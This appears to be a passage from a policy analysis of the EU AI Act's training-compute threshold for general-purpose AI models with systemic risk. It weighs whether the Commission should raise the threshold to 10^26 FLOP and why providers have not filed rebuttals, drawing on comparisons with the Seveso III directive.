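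But novelty did not deter platforms, which filed rebuttals within months of the Digital Markets Act taking effect. AI providers have had 16 months.

The better version of the recency explanation is that the providers with the easiest cases may not have had to comply yet. Most of the models on Epoch AI's list were on the market before August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027. If these providers notify the Commission in 2027 without contesting their models' classification, recency will no longer be a plausible explanation. Some may withdraw their old models instead, which would leave the question open.

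None of this applies to Seveso III. Its hazard categories took effect in 2015, and governments have had more than a decade to notify a substance.

### Changing the threshold for everyone

Under Seveso, an exclusion and a higher threshold both need new legislation, but a government that asks for a higher threshold does not have to prove that an accident is impossible. Heavy fuel oil and dilute bleach both got higher thresholds in 2012. Industry worried that the directive would hold back hydrogen as an energy carrier, and the European Commission also considered doubling hydrogen's lower-tier threshold, but the adopted directive kept it at 5 tonnes.

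The AI Act makes a general change much easier, because Article 51(3) allows the Commission to amend the compute threshold by delegated act, without a new law. One such act could relieve dozens of providers at once, and none of them would have to submit evidence about its own model.

Article 51(3) gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that may justify changing the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute, but better hardware is a reason to raise it, because 10^25 FLOP becomes cheaper and more ordinary models cross the threshold. The threshold is meant to "reflect the state of the art", and the Commission has to judge which development matters more.

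Under the AI Act, the Commission "shall" act "when necessary", so its power is also a duty, but it has no deadline. In 2015 the General Court ruled, in a case brought by Sweden, that the Commission had broken EU law by failing to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals before a deadline set in legislation. A government that sued over the AI threshold would first have to show that a change had become necessary.

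#### The case for 10^26

Industry asked for a higher threshold before the rules took effect. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned company paper from 2025 in the German parliament's lobby register, called for a quick delegated act raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before August 2025. It argued that the existing figure covered less capable models than legislators had intended. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on local firms.

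Erben and colleagues recommend the same figure for a different reason. They want the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that the regulator can examine each one properly. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), which is almost two people per model if there are 20 models. GovAI expects 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If all of them were on sale in the EU, which is unlikely, each person would have about three to nine models to examine.

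Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have a large immediate effect. Epoch AI gives compute estimates for 25 of the 33 models on its list, and only two of those are above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both listed models from the French company Mistral would drop out, which may help explain France's interest in the change.

The effect of raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would not last. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, a little under half the number it forecasts above 10^25. If the compute behind leading models keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, the increase offsets only 17 to 20 months of growth.

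A threshold that moves automatically would avoid this problem. Erben and colleagues consider setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. With Grok-3 as the reference, that would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and six of Epoch AI's 25 estimates would have been above it. But a developer could not be sure where the threshold would be when its training run finished, and a leading company could influence the threshold by choosing when to disclose a large run. For now, Erben and colleagues prefer a fixed number that is reviewed twice a year.

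#### The case against

The main objection is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability, so a higher threshold would miss more of the models that matter. *Beyond Training* (2026) points to inference, the computation a model uses when it answers a question. A developer can have a model reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. The paper argues that a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that uses more computation to answer. The figures are illustrative, but a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be far below either threshold.

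Specialised models raise a similar problem. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, because Annex XIII mentions biological sequences and the model is among the most capable of its kind. ESM3 is already below the existing threshold, so the paper supports using designation more. It is also debatable whether a protein model is general-purpose. Still, a higher threshold would leave more cases to designation.

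A higher threshold would also give the European Commission less information, because it does not expect providers of models below the threshold to notify it. Erben and colleagues write that the threshold does not have to be perfect, because the Commission can designate models that the threshold misses.

The Commission may not be ready to do this. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission gave low priority to the criteria for designating models in an internal document. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the same document lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. If the Commission raised the threshold before developing the criteria, models between the old and new figures would for a time face neither a presumption nor a clear test.

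#### Where the matter stands

In July 2025 the Commission planned to brief member states on an update that September, and preferred to keep the update separate from the wider simplification of EU digital law. *AI View* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, listed a delegated act on the threshold as tentatively scheduled for 2026. By late July the threshold had not changed. Uuk's summary of the AI Board meeting on 18 November mentions a review of technological developments but no change to the threshold.

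As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a delegated act. If the Commission adopted one this month, Parliament and the Council would normally have three months to object, and could extend that by another three. A new threshold is therefore unlikely to apply before March 2027.

The prospect of a higher threshold may discourage rebuttals. A provider whose model used 2 × 10^25 FLOP could spend months arguing that the model is exceptional, or wait for a higher threshold that would exclude it automatically. The duties apply in the meantime, but waiting requires no evidence and no admission that the model is weak. If the Commission announced that it would keep the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and rebuttals followed, that would be good evidence for this explanation. An absence of rebuttals after an increase would be little evidence either way, because most potential applicants would no longer need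 an exception.

### Compute as a first filter

Much recent research treats compute as a way to choose which models to examine. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that compute may be most useful as an initial metric for identifying models that need further oversight and evaluation. *Beyond Training* reports that even researchers sympathetic to compute thresholds accept that regulators also need capability evaluations and monitoring after release.

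There is less agreement about what capability evidence should be able to do. The unsigned industry paper describes evaluations as the best measure and proposes letting companies choose a capability test instead of the compute threshold. But it also says that benchmarks do not yet offer legal certainty, because models quickly reach the top scores and new tests replace the old ones.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a system that could pause AI development, objects to using evaluations as the main trigger. Evaluators can test only for dangers they have thought of, so a model might pass every test and still be dangerous in an unexpected way. The paper proposes using broad evaluations to adjust the compute threshold over time. On that view, test results that reveal little danger are a reason to reconsider the threshold, but a poor reason to exempt a particular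 model from oversight.

Under the AI Act, the heavy duties, including evaluation, start as soon as a model crosses the threshold, and a provider that wants to disprove the presumption has to ask for a review. A regulator using the threshold as a first filter would instead examine every model above it and then decide which ones need those duties. If the AI Office ran a standard capability test on every notified model, exceptions would become routine. But it would need far more than 36 evaluators, or far fewer models to test, which is one more argument for a higher threshold.

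### Whether an unused exception is worth having

An exception can be useful even if nobody applies for one. Legislators knew that training compute was a crude measure when they chose it, and a right to present contrary evidence makes its use fairer. The Commission must also give reasons if it rejects that evidence, and a court can review them. A company may also have more bargaining power in informal discussions because it could file a rebuttal, even if it never does.

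The exception also makes the rule easier to defend in court. EU judges ask whether a measure goes further than its purpose requires, and the Commission can point out that a harmless model can be exempted. In *SGI*, a 2010 case about a Belgian tax rule, the Court of Justice held that a taxpayer suspected of an artificial arrangement must have the chance to show a commercial justification, without undue administrative constraints. The case is only a rough guide, because judges usually give EU legislators more freedom than national tax authorities, but it suggests that a chance to present evidence counts for more if people can realistically use it.

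That condition gives critics of unused exceptions their best argument. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicted that the compute threshold would matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives a regulator with scarce resources an actual cutoff. An exception that nobody can use may even do harm, because officials can answer complaints about an outdated threshold by pointing to the rebuttal clause, and so put off the general correction that most affected companies need.

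Experts may have found the existing clause inadequate. In July 2025 Bertuzzi reported that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and "adding a rebuttal mechanism", although Article 52(2) had been law for almost a year. They may have had a simpler or faster procedure in mind.

The criticism is more convincing for Article 4 of Seveso III, which operators cannot invoke themselves and which excludes nothing without new legislation. An AI provider can file its own case and get a decision from the Commission alone, though that decision may not arrive while the model is still worth selling. The Commission could reduce some of the doubt by publishing its first acceptance, without the company's name and trade secrets, so that other providers could see how long it took and what evidence was enough.
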